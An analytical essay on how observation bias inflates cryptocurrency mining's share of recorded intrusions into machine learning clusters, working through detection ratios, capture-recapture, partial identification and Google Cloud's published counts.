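# Observation bias in the record of intrusions into machine learning infrastructure

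## Machine learning infrastructure and what intruders do with it

Machine learning infrastructure is the equipment on which organizations train and run AI models: computers, specialized chips called accelerators, software that divides work among them, and servers that deliver a model's answers to users. Like other networked computers, these machines suffer intrusions, meaning any unauthorized access. In most of the break-ins that have become public, the intruders used the victim's hardware to mine cryptocurrency, running calculations that a currency such as Monero rewards with new coins. Security researchers call this cryptojacking. According to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* (2026), an analysis of a cloud worm by the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, nearly all moderately sophisticated campaigns against cloud systems in general install a mining program at some point.

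Even if nearly every known break-in at an AI cluster involves mining, miners may or may not be nearly the only intruders. A miner uses processor time and sometimes money, and owners tend to watch both. Someone who copies a password file or reads a research team's notes uses almost none of either. Quiet intrusions, as the term is used here, are those whose purpose needs neither heavy computation nor contact with the victim. They could be rare, or common but seldom found. The record, meaning the intrusions that somebody has discovered, classified and published or counted, might look much the same in either case. Observation bias is the difference between the record and reality that arises because some intrusions are more likely than others to enter the record.

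### Inside a cluster

A cluster is a group of computers, or nodes, that work together. In an AI cluster, many nodes have accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the arithmetic of machine learning far faster than ordinary processors. Renting a GPU machine on demand from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year, according to Oligo Security in March 2024.

A scheduler decides which node runs each job. Kubernetes, the most widely used one, runs programs inside isolated packages called containers, groups the containers into "pods" and places each pod on a node with room for it. Ray, another open-source system, splits a Python program across many nodes and often runs on top of Kubernetes. When a researcher submits a job, the scheduler finds free processors and starts the researcher's code on them. After training, inference servers load the model and use it to answer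 users' requests.

Every node in a distributed training run must be able to read and write the same datasets at the same time, as NVIDIA's *Shared Storage* explains. According to Ray's *Configure persistent storage*, a training job that spans several nodes and saves checkpoints stops with an error if the operator hasn't set up shared or cloud storage. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model partway through training, and it contains the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights are stored as files, and a copy works as well as the original. In 2024, RAND, an American research organization, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer.

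Running jobs also hold credentials. A job may have to fetch data from cloud storage, report its progress to an outside service or download a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and each of these steps needs a password or token that the program can read. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, each pod also receives credentials by default for a service account, an identity meant for software rather than a person.

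### Why running a job often means reading the data

A job is a program that runs with whatever access the scheduler gives it. An intruder who can submit one can use it to list the checkpoint folder, open the dataset or print every token in its environment, just as a researcher's code could.

Ray's maintainers warn in its *Security* documentation that anyone who can reach the job service over the network can execute arbitrary code on the cluster. Ray does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. It also does not try to isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other. The maintainers expect operators to provide security outside Ray, with network controls and separate clusters. Since version 2.52.0, operators have also been able to require a token from anyone who connects. The maintainers describe this as a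 second layer of defence, not a replacement for an isolated network.

Kubernetes has much finer permissions, but the result is similar. An operator can divide a cluster into named partitions, called namespaces, and let a user create pods in only one of them. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, that permission "implicitly grants access" to the stored passwords, configuration and storage volumes in the namespace, because a new pod can attach them. The pod can also run under any service account in the namespace and take on that account's powers.

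Oligo Security's researchers examined Ray servers that attackers had already entered. They found production database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights. An intruder who can run code on a cluster left at its defaults can often read the model too. Some operators restrict access more tightly. The AI developer Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorize access to model weights. If the control works, an intruder can't read the model just by running code.

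### Access and purpose

How an intruder got in is therefore weak evidence of what the intruder wanted. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry on a campaign against Ray clusters, *ShadowRay* (2024), lists GPU mining, the theft of password hashes and the opening of reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. The intruders did all of this through one flaw. The worm that SentinelLABS analysed uses the same job service on Ray clusters to collect credentials, but it installs no miner and removes a rival group's tools.

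One intruder can also have several purposes. *A Floating Battleground*, a 2022 study by Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues for the security firm Trend Micro, describes criminals whose main business is selling access to hacked servers. While a server is up for sale, they run a miner on it for extra income. The eventual buyer typically installs ransomware or steals data. An administrator who inspects the server before it sells will find the miner but miss the intruders' main business.

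The purposes differ a good deal in what they need and what they leave behind.

| Purpose | Computation | Network traffic | Time | Trace the owner might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Heavy and continuous | Small but steady | As long as possible, though every hour pays | High processor load, slow services, sometimes a larger bill |
| Credential theft | Almost none | Kilobytes | Minutes | An unfamiliar job or connection; later, use of the keys elsewhere |
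| Theft of data or weights | Little | Often gigabytes or more | Minutes to weeks | A surge or long trickle of outbound data |
| Long-term spying | Little | Small and occasional | Months or years | Odd logins, an account or program nobody can explain |

Fuentes and colleagues measured the first of these traces by running XMRig, a common mining program, on their own cloud machine, which also hosted a web service. Average processor use rose from 13% to 100%, the projected cost of the machine rose from about $20 to $130 a month, and the web service became sluggish or unusable. An owner can notice these changes without suspecting an intruder. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) lists further signs, such as connections to known mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power) and new machines in regions the customer does not normally use.

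Those dollar figures do not apply to an AI cluster. The test machine had an ordinary processor and a price that rose with use, whereas a company that rents accelerators at a flat hourly rate pays the same whether they are busy or idle. High load is also a weaker sign of cryptojacking on a cluster. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, describes unusual processor activity as a common indicator "especially on idle systems", but accelerators in the middle of a training run are already busy. The owner would probably first notice that training had slowed down.

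Credential theft leaves much less evidence. The worm in SentinelLABS's analysis encrypts the data it gathers and sends it out in pieces of 2,800 bytes, small enough to fit in messages on Telegram, a chat service. The worm also leaves other traces because it installs itself permanently and scans for new machines to infect. Those traces come from spreading, and an intruder who wanted the keys to one particular cluster could leave out the scanning.

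Model weights are harder to steal because they are large. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, or 50 million of those Telegram-sized pieces. Copying it takes about 19 minutes over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, but 13 days at one megabit per second. Anthropic has introduced limits on outbound traffic, which it described as preliminary, so that a thief must either move slowly or produce a burst of traffic that monitoring can catch. Without such limits, a 140-gigabyte transfer can look like routine work on a cluster that moves datasets and checkpoints all day.

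A spy may not need to steal a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that the techniques behind a model are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A training method can fit in a few pages of text, which no bandwidth limit will stop. But this kind of intruder needs time to be there when the next idea is written down, and each return visit is another chance for someone to notice.

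### Four steps into the record

Even an intrusion that leaves a clear trace enters the record only if people notice it, investigate it, label it, and either publish it or add it to a count. Cases, or facts about them, can drop out at any of these steps.

Default logging makes some intrusions easier to notice than others. CloudTrail, the activity log for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, records events that create, change or delete resources by default. AWS's *WKLD.07* guidance states that these events do not include reads of individual stored files. Customers can log those reads for an additional charge, as AWS's *Logging data events* explains. The default log therefore records an intruder starting new machines to mine cryptocurrency, but not one using a valid key to download a model from storage.

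Investigation takes staff time, and defenders tend to give mining a low priority because they regard it as fairly harmless, according to Fuentes and colleagues. An administrator who deletes the miner and rebuilds the server may also erase the only evidence that someone copied the credentials. Losing that evidence can inflate mining's share of recorded intrusions, but quick removal can also reduce it. A miner removed in five minutes may never reach an incident response firm, which victims hire to investigate serious break-ins, and so may never appear in that firm's statistics.

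The label then leaves out some of what the investigators learned. Wiz, a cloud security company, classifies a 2025 campaign against Ray clusters as cryptomining, although its analysts note that the attackers' code also searched for cloud and database secrets. The label is fair, but anyone who tallies campaigns by label will count this one as mining and record no credential theft.

The last stage is publication, where the totals depend heavily on whether campaigns or victims are counted. Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters in its first investigation of Ray, while MITRE's catalogue has a single entry for the whole campaign, so the two counts differ by a factor of hundreds. Some cases are never published. A company that discovers a theft of its own research, and has no legal duty to disclose it, has obvious reasons to stay silent.

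### The argument for bias and two replies

Intruders can use the same access to mine cryptocurrency, steal or spy. Mining disturbs things that owners already watch, such as speed and cost, while theft and spying disturb them little or not at all. Mining is therefore more likely to be found within a given time, so it will make up a larger share of recorded intrusions than of actual ones. The size of this bias depends on how much the chances of discovery differ. Because of it, the scarcity of spies in the record is weaker evidence of their absence from AI clusters than it would be if all intrusions were equally likely to be found. This doesn't show that spies are common there.

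Cryptocurrency mining probably is more common than other kinds of intrusion, for economic reasons. It is profitable on almost any machine, and the miner needs no buyer and doesn't need to know whose server it is. Fuentes and colleagues note that even a few hours of access can turn a profit, whereas crimes based on stolen information typically take longer to pay off. Comparatively few clusters hold weights worth stealing, while an attacker with an automated tool can profitably mine on thousands of servers that no spy would bother to enter. But even if mining is the most frequent kind of intrusion, it can still be overrepresented in the record.

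The other reply is that miners hide too. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who held processor use to about 60%, gave their miner the name of a system process, and hid its GPU use so that Ray's dashboard showed 0%. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a paper on automating the search for miners, reports that cloud administrators often have to look for them by hand among large numbers of machines and harmless programs. Some mining therefore goes unseen as well, which narrows the gap in visibility but is unlikely to close it. Unlike a thief who has copied a key and loses nothing by staying idle, a miner earns only by computing. Holding the load to 60% gives up two-fifths of the possible income and still leaves more than half of the victim's processor capacity in use.

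## How unequal detection distorts a count of intrusions

The worked examples below show how far unequal chances of discovery can inflate mining's share of known intrusions. Their inputs are illustrative and were not measured on any real cluster.

### From observed odds to true odds

Odds are a convenient way to describe a mix of two kinds of case. If the record holds 95 mining intrusions and 5 quiet ones, the odds of mining to quiet are 95 to 5, or 19. Let M and Q stand for the numbers of mining and quiet intrusions that really took place, and m and q for their detection probabilities, meaning the chance that somebody discovers an intrusion of that kind within a stated time. Defenders will find about M × m mining cases and Q × q quiet ones. Dividing one by the other gives:

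observed odds = (M ÷ Q) × (m ÷ q) = true odds × detection ratio

Suppose defenders discover 90% of mining intrusions and 10% of quiet ones, a detection ratio of 9. The 95 known mining cases then imply about 106 in total (95 ÷ 0.9), and the 5 known quiet cases imply 50 (5 ÷ 0.1). Mining is still the majority, but its share falls from 95% of known intrusions to 68% of the estimated total, while the quiet share rises from 5% to 32%.

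Only the ratio of the two detection probabilities affects the estimated mix of intrusions. Detection probabilities of 9% for mining and 1% for quiet intrusions would also put mining at 68%, although the same 100 known cases would then represent about 1,056 mining intrusions and 500 quiet ones. Mining remains the majority as long as the detection ratio is below 19, the ratio of mining to quiet intrusions among the known cases.

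The ratio probably varies a good deal between victims. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of security at small Australian businesses, notes that owners without technical training notice when a system or its data becomes unavailable, while subtle attacks such as data theft take active monitoring to find. Leslie, Harang and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, studied 41 clients of one security provider. They caution that a client's past count may be far too low if a less capable defender counted the intrusions. A ratio measured at one company is therefore weak evidence about the ratio at another. The ratio could even be smaller where it matters most, because the two detection probabilities move closer together if spies prefer AI developers with good monitoring and miners take whatever neglected server they find.

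### Recording rules as a second filter

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) lists reporting and recording as the steps that follow discovery. These steps add a factor of the same form, the publication ratio, which is the chance that a discovered mining case enters the public record divided by the same chance for a discovered quiet case.

observed odds = true odds × detection ratio × publication ratio

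This second ratio can be above or below 1. It rises when companies keep thefts secret, and falls when security firms write up every espionage case they find but skip routine mining cases. With the same 95 and 5 cases and a detection ratio of 9, a publication ratio of 3 would lower the estimate of mining's true share to 41%, while a ratio of one-third would raise it to 86%.

Recording rules can shift the mix of incidents in a record by far more than a factor of three. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared the breach notices that American states publish. Indiana requires a notice for every breach that affects one of its residents, and Washington only for those that affect more than 500. These larger breaches make up 7% of Indiana's list and 90% of Washington's, so the odds that a listed breach is this large are about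 120 times higher in Washington. The two states may not suffer the same breaches, but most of the gap must come from the difference in rules.

Spying is especially easy for a reporting rule to exclude. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) used freedom of information requests to collect the reports that British operators must file when an incident has "a significant impact on the continuity" of an essential service. In English healthcare, five cyberattacks met that threshold in 2024, and all five were ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Spying that interrupts no service would not normally meet it. Ali and Hicks also classified 14 advisories about real attacks, published that year by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies. Five concerned espionage and five ransomware. The advisories don't give the true mix either,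 because they cover other victims and the agencies choose what to publish. The paper also cites an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, and that revenue, industry and type of incident affect which ones do.

A biased count can still be useful for measuring change. If both ratios stay constant, then when the observed odds double, the true odds have doubled too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, rely on this when they estimate trends in harm from AI systems, because a stable bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a level. But constant ratios are hard to guarantee for intrusions. A new tool that finds miners suddenly changes the detection ratio, and a new law can change the publication ratio as quickly. Australian breach notifications rose by 712% in a year when reporting became mandatory, according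 to a figure cited by Avanzi and colleagues, but this doesn't mean that breaches themselves rose eightfold.

### What a count of zero allows

Some samples contain no quiet intrusions. Dividing zero by any detection probability gives zero, so the method used on the 5 quiet cases fails here. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main faults of raw incident counts. A better approach is to estimate how common quiet intrusions could be even though the sample contains none.

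A sample of 50 recorded intrusions, the size of one that Google published from its cloud, might contain no quiet cases. If quiet cases made up a share s of everything that enters the record, the chance of drawing such a sample would be (1 − s)^50. That chance is 5% when s is about 5.8%, and lower for any larger share, so the 95% upper bound on s is about 5.8%.

But 5.8% is a limit on the quiet share of recorded intrusions. We can get a limit on their share of all intrusions by converting 5.8% to odds (about 0.062 quiet cases per mining case), multiplying by the detection ratio and converting back. The table shows the results for several ratios, next to the earlier example of 95 mining and 5 quiet cases. The calculation assumes that publication favours neither kind.

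| Detection ratio | Mining's true share, if the record holds 95 mining and 5 quiet cases | Upper bound on the true quiet share, if the record holds 50 cases and none is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 68% | 36% |
| 19 | 50% | 54% |
| 100 | 16% | 86% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. A true quiet share of zero fits the same sample at every ratio, so an 86% bound is not evidence that spies are common. If miners are a hundred times easier to find than spies, an analyst can learn almost nothing about how common spies are from 50 cases without one.

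A larger sample lowers the bound. With no quiet case among 500, the bound at a ratio of 100 falls from 86% to 38%, but at a ratio of 1,000 it would be 86% again. The calculation also treats the cases as independent draws, but fifty clusters that one worm entered in a week are closer to a single draw. For a sample of 50 victims from five campaigns, the right bound may be the one for five cases, which is 45% before any correction for detection. The five English healthcare reports are also too few. Even if spies were as likely as extortionists to trigger a report, five cases without a spy could not rule out an espionage share of 36%, the share in the advisories that Ali and Hicks examined.

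### New intrusions and ongoing ones

The counts so far have been of intrusions that begin in a given period. An owner who wonders whether somebody is inside the cluster today is asking about intrusions in progress, and long intrusions make up a larger share of those.

On an average day, the number of intrusions under way equals the number that begin each day multiplied by their average length in days. Suppose 100 mining intrusions begin each year and last 14 days on average, while 10 quiet ones begin and last 122 days. Quiet intrusions are then 9% of new intrusions. But the mining intrusions total 1,400 days a year and the quiet ones 1,220. Dividing by 365 gives an average of about 3.8 mining intrusions and 3.3 quiet ones in progress, so quiet intrusions are 47% of those under way. This difference doesn't depend on detection rates, so even with a complete record of new intrusions, a system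 owner who relied on their proportions would underestimate the share of current intrusions that are quiet.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction between incidence, the rate of new infections, and prevalence, the number of people infected at a given time. An insurer that expects to pay for each new break-in needs to know the incidence of intrusions, while a developer deciding whether to search its systems before a large training run needs to know their prevalence.

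Among quiet intrusions, the correction gives more weight to long-term spying, because those intrusions accumulate. Someone who copies a set of keys and leaves within minutes hardly adds to the number of intrusions in progress, even though the keys may work for months. The calculation also needs mean durations, but incident responders usually publish median dwell times, and only for detected intrusions. A few stays of several years can raise the mean a great deal without changing the median.

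### Why recent data miss slow discoveries

Long dwell times can also make recent counts too low, even if defenders eventually find every intruder, because a report on last quarter's intrusions can include only those already discovered.

The simplest model assumes that an undiscovered intrusion has the same chance of discovery every day, however long it has lasted. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution. Half the cases remain hidden after one median, a quarter after two, and so on:

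share discovered after t days = 1 − (½)^(t ÷ median)

Defenders find 99% of intrusions within 90 days if the median time to detection is 14 days, but 40% if the median is 122 days. The detection ratio after 90 days is therefore about 2.5, even though defenders will eventually find both kinds of intrusion. After a year, they have found nearly 100% and 87% respectively, and the ratio has fallen to about 1.1.

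Annual reports mix old cases with new ones. If intrusions start evenly through the year and the analyst counts on 31 December, the same medians imply the report includes about 94% of that year's mining intrusions and 58% of its quiet ones. A reader who compared it with a complete count for an earlier year would see a drop in quiet intrusions even if the true number had not changed.

Avanzi and colleagues found this effect in breach data from eight states that publish both the date of a breach and the date of its notice. The researchers arranged the notices in a table, with a row for each quarter in which breaches occurred and a column for each length of delay. The rows for older quarters show how reports arrive over time, and a model of that pattern can estimate the missing cells for recent quarters. Insurers use the same technique to estimate claims that customers have not yet made. Organizations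 reported at least 80% of breaches within a year and 90% within a year and a half. The raw counts fell after 2020, but the counts that included an estimate of late reports rose.

Analysts could do the same for intrusions, with separate tables for mining and quiet cases. They would need the date of entry, which investigators can't always establish. The method also estimates delays from reports that eventually arrived, so it leaves out intrusions that nobody ever discovers.

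### Estimating the cases on no list

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see. They estimate the total from the overlap between two samples, a method called capture-recapture. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and lets them go, then later checks how many fish in a second catch have tags.

Two lists of intrusions can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one security company knows of 60 intrusions, another knows of 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first company knows of 30 of the second's 50 cases, or 60%. If it also knows of 60% of all intrusions, the total is 100. The formula multiplies the two list sizes and divides by the overlap: 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The companies know of 80 different cases between them, which would leave 20 on neither list.

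*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. It estimated that two major lists of reports over 80 days had captured about 40% of scams but 80% of the blocks of network addresses involved, so the estimated coverage depended on which unit was counted. The method suits phishing better than spying because a phisher has to contact victims, any of whom can report the scam.

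The weak step is inferring "60% of all cases" from "60% of the second company's cases". *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the formula's assumption that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught, but some intrusions are easier to detect than others. Suppose there are 100 mining cases, which the two companies detect with probabilities of 60% and 50%, and 100 quiet cases, which each company detects with a probability of 5%. On average, the companies' lists will hold 65 and 55 cases and share about 30. The formula then gives a total of about 118, although there are 200 cases. If neither company could detect the quiet cases, the estimate would be 100, even if there were a million of them.

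Splitting the lists by type to remedy this can leave too few cases for an estimate. In this example, each company would know of about five quiet cases, and there is a 78% chance that the two would have none in common, in which case the formula would divide by zero.

Adding more lists doesn't remove the difficulty. Three lists produce eight possible patterns of presence and absence, but analysts can observe only seven. According to *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), the missing pattern is always the one for cases on no list, so analysts need an assumption to estimate how many such cases there are. With two lists, they must rule out some form of dependence between the lists, according to *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) adds that models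 that fit the observed lists identically can produce arbitrarily different totals, and that an analyst who can't justify an assumption for a particular data set should publish no estimate from it.

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, are an unusually good test of how much lists of attacks overlap. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared four academic observatories over four and a half years. Two were honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do to them, and two were network telescopes, which record stray traffic sent to unused internet addresses. Together they recorded about 28.5 million targets, counting an address once for each day on which an attack on it began. Only 0.55% appeared in all four datasets, partly because honeypots and telescopes detect different types of attack.

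The two honeypots agreed much better, and each had recorded more than half of the other's targets. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate that each had caught more than half of all attacks. Yet when the company Netscout compared the academic data with part of its own, no single observatory had recorded more than 15.2% of Netscout's targets. Netscout's data also covered attack types that a honeypot can't see, which lowers the figure, but capture-recapture overestimates coverage when both lists miss the same attacks. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) reported a similar gap, finding only 8.18% of the attacks visible at a large internet exchange in data from a worldwide honeypot network. The exchange data, which left out attacks below one gigabit per second, contained under 1% of the honeypots' targets.

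Lists also tend to overlap on the most conspicuous cases. Netscout could confirm between 2% and 6% of each observatory's targets, but 20% of those that all four had recorded. Hiesgen and colleagues think these were probably large attacks that used several methods at once. In a count of intrusions, this kind of overlap makes coverage look better than it is. Two security companies may agree closely about cryptocurrency miners because both watch processor load, but their agreement would be no evidence about intruders who don't raise it.

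### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An analyst who finds no believable assumption strong enough to give a single number can use a weaker one and accept a range, an approach economists call partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates two sources of uncertainty that people often confuse. The uncertainty from a small sample shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. He argues that researchers should report the range that the data and credible assumptions allow, and criticizes exact estimates that rest on unsupported assumptions.

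The record of intrusions has much the same defect as early COVID-19 data, which came mostly from people who had symptoms or had been close to a known case. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated the range of infection rates consistent with such data. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. Without assumptions about untested people, the infection rate could lie anywhere in a range at least 99.5 percentage points wide. They then assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people, and that between 10% and 40% of those who tested negative were infected. These assumptions narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

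That range is still very wide, but such bounds can rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. The same approach put the fatality rate among all infected people at no more than 8.6%, because the confirmed cases had left out so many mild ones.

The equivalent assumption for intrusions is that a mining case is at least as likely to enter the record as a quiet one. This is fairly easy to defend where publication doesn't strongly favour espionage cases. If the record holds 95 mining and 5 quiet cases, the assumption implies that mining's true share is at most 95%, leaving sampling error aside, but it sets no lower limit. To set one, the analyst has to cap how many times more likely a mining case is than a quiet one to be detected and published. A cap of 9 gives a range of 68% to 95%, and a cap of 100 gives 16% to 95%.

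*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes almost this approach to COVID-19. It sets limits on how selective the testing was, partly because such limits can be defended without first assuming how prevalent infection was. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose partial identification for databases of AI incidents, which over-represent highly visible events, but they do not calculate any bounds. Mengesha and colleagues say that an analyst should decline to estimate a quantity if experts' plausible range for it spans more than two orders of magnitude. That rule would apply to an analyst who couldn't rule out a detection ratio of several hundred.

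Nobody can calculate the detection ratio from the record alone, because the record gives only the observed odds and the equation has at least two unknowns. Observed odds of 19 could come from true odds of 19 and a detection ratio of 1, true odds of 2.1 and a ratio of 9, or true odds of 0.19 and a ratio of 100. Collecting ten times as many cases by the same means would measure the observed odds more precisely but would not rule out any of these combinations.

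Evidence from outside a record can show how much the record has missed. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) describes a way to see possibly all of the payments made by victims of the DeadBolt ransomware. It estimates DeadBolt's revenue at $2.47 million, 39 times the estimate that would have come from using two popular services that scan the internet for affected machines.

For AI clusters, the closest equivalent would be a thorough examination of randomly chosen clusters. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* applies the same idea to health data, using a designed sample to calibrate unrepresentative lists. Investigators could check what fraction of the mining intrusions they found, and what fraction of the quiet ones, the owners already knew about. The ratio of these fractions would be the detection ratio for intrusions still in progress.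 Investigators would probably need a large sample, since most clusters may hold no intruder of either kind, and they could still miss a spy who had deleted the logs and left.

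## Counts from cloud providers and from incident responders

Without a random sample of clusters, the best available numbers come from companies that regularly see many intrusions. A cloud provider can count compromised machines among its customers, and an incident response firm can count the cases it investigates. Google publishes both kinds of figure because it runs a large cloud and owns Mandiant, an incident response firm. The two kinds are hard to reconcile. In 2021, Google found cryptocurrency mining on 86% of a group of compromised machines. In the second half of 2025, intruders went after data in 73% of Mandiant's cloud cases and hijacked the victim's resources in 5%.

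### How customers and providers notice mining

High processor load, unfamiliar machines and a rising bill can reveal mining to a customer who has no security software. An intruder with a stolen cloud account can rent new virtual machines at the owner's expense. The cloud security company Sysdig (2024) described an attack that launched more than 500 machines for mining in 20 seconds. Tim Peacock, a product manager at Google, wrote that a single attack can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing charges within days. Google Cloud's *H1 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024) advises customers to set alerts for sudden spikes in new virtual machines.

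Google also sells detectors built for mining. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes two of them, both part of the paid tiers of its Security Command Center. VM Threat Detection searches the memory of running virtual machines for the digital fingerprints of known mining programs and for patterns such as the constants in a currency's mining calculation. Event Threat Detection reads logs and produces an alert when a machine looks up or contacts an internet address associated with mining. Google tells customers to watch for these alerts around the clock, because intruders often start mining at night, on weekends and on holidays.

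These methods work because any program that mines Monero must run the calculation that Monero's rules prescribe and send the results to other computers, usually those of a pool. An intruder can rename the program or slow it down, as the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 did, but can't mine without doing the calculation. Copying a file of weights needs no special program, so detectors have no equivalent pattern to look for.

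Some of the alerts could also catch a thief. Google Cloud treats certain events as early warnings of mining: the key to a service account turns up on the code-sharing site GitHub, someone changes a cloud service through the anonymity network Tor, or a long-unused service account becomes active. None of these depends on what the intruder does next. They narrow the gap in visibility for intruders who start from a leaked key, but not for those who use a current employee's login from an ordinary IP address.

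Google trusts its mining detectors enough to offer customers some protection if the detectors fail. The terms of Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* let a customer reclaim computing charges from undetected mining as credits, up to $1 million in any 12 months. The customer must have followed Google's recommended settings and must file within 30 days of the start of the attack. Google owes nothing for charges incurred after it sends an alert, and one of the early warnings counts as an alert. The program covers only Linux virtual machines. It excludes Kubernetes, and therefore many AI clusters.

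Claimants must also provide evidence on request, such as logs and the mining software, which Google uses to improve its detectors. Mining that the detectors miss can therefore still enter Google's data if the customer notices the bill in time. The program covers only computing time, so a customer whose model is stolen from the same machine cannot claim for that loss. One reason may be that a provider can calculate the cost of mining from its own usage records, while a stolen model has no obvious price.

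Providers do offer detectors for data theft. Google Cloud's guidance on cryptocurrency attacks recommends watching for mass downloads from storage, database exports, and exports to public storage or unfamiliar projects. These alerts are less useful on an AI cluster, where large transfers are routine. A known mining program, by contrast, is suspicious on almost any machine.

Google Cloud's *September 2022 Threat Horizons Report* (2022) infers from miners' methods that they often expect defenders to find and block them promptly, and that they rely on compromising many machines rather than keeping any one of them. This is evidence that the detection probability of mining is high, at least on Google's cloud, but it doesn't provide the other term in the detection ratio.

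### Fifty compromised machines in 2021

The 86% figure comes from Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (November 2021), which reported that 43 of 50 recently compromised machines on Google's cloud were mining cryptocurrency. Intruders used 10% of the machines to scan the internet for vulnerable systems and 8% to attack other targets. The full report, *Threat Horizons* (2021), adds that 6% hosted malware, 4% hosted other unauthorized content, 2% took part in denial-of-service attacks and 2% sent spam.

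The percentages add up to 118% because some machines had more than one use. They correspond to 59 uses on 50 machines, 16 of them something other than mining. If each of the seven machines without a miner had at least one of those 16 uses, then at most nine of the 43 mining machines had another listed use. Most of the machines were therefore only mining, as far as Google could see.

The list has no entry for data theft. Google wrote that theft "did not appear to be the objective" of these compromises but did not describe how it looked for theft. An intruder can copy a key before starting a miner. Evidence of copying is often missing, while a running miner can be identified without logs. Google's H1 2024 edition cites a finding by the security firm Sophos that investigators lacked logs or other measurements in nearly half of incidents.

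Every activity on Google's list either uses a lot of computing power or storage, or reaches outsiders who can complain. The list would look like this if Google had found the 50 machines through alerts and complaints, but also if no quiet intruder had entered them.

Google did not say how it chose the 50 cases. They might have been consecutive cases from one team, a random draw from a longer list, or machines that a mining detector had flagged, in which case the 86% would partly reflect what the detector was built to find. Google also did not say how many customers owned the machines, so readers cannot tell how independent the 50 cases were.

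The routes of entry give a better idea of which machines were in the sample. Nearly half (48%) had a weak password, no password or an unprotected programming interface, and 26% ran vulnerable software that the owner had installed. Intruders broke into one machine within about 30 minutes of its going online. In 58% of the mining cases whose timing Google could reconstruct, the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, too fast for a person to have looked around first. Google's analysts concluded that the intruders had scanned the company's range of internet addresses rather than picking out particular customers.

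The timing supports this conclusion better than Google's reason, that most of the machines were used for mining and not for data theft. Spies can also target many victims at once. In the September 2022 edition, Christopher Porter, the head of threat intelligence for Google Cloud, wrote that government-backed groups want access to as many victims' networks as possible, so that losing access to one does not end the mission. Still, a machine with no password probably holds less of interest to a spy than an AI developer's cluster does.

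Google's sample is a reasonable guide to what happens to neglected servers, but a weaker one to what happens to AI clusters, which have different hardware and data. According to Trend Micro, attackers who exploit standard vulnerabilities in the cloud rarely land on machines with GPUs, and criminal groups there mine cryptocurrency mainly on ordinary processors. Some of the miners in Google's sample mined Chia, a currency that rewards storage space, and would have filled disks without keeping a processor busy.

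### The mining share after 2021

Google continued to publish figures on what intruders did in its cloud, but it changed both the unit and the categories.

| Period | What Google counted | Mining's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 compromised machines | 86% |
| April to June 2022 | Incidents | 65% |
| 2023 | Compromises | 65.4% |
| January to June 2024 | Intrusions | Nearly 59% |
| July to December 2024 | Actions after entry | No mining category |
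| July to December 2025 | Routes of entry | No breakdown by purpose |

The figure for early 2024 appears in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024), a post in which Anton Chuvakin of Google quotes from that year's second edition.

Mining may really have declined after 2021. If the 50 machines were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop to 65%. But the change of unit from machines to incidents might explain it. Counting machines gives mining a larger share than counting incidents does, because a miner earns more money from every extra machine, while a spy may need only the one that holds the data.

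The later samples also seem to be small. The charts don't give totals, but they give percentages with decimals, which only some totals could produce. The percentages in the 2023 chart of what intruders did require at least 104 cases, 68 of them mining. If the true total was close to 104, the sampling error is about nine percentage points in either direction, and the fall in mining's share from 65% to 59% in early 2024 may be due to chance.

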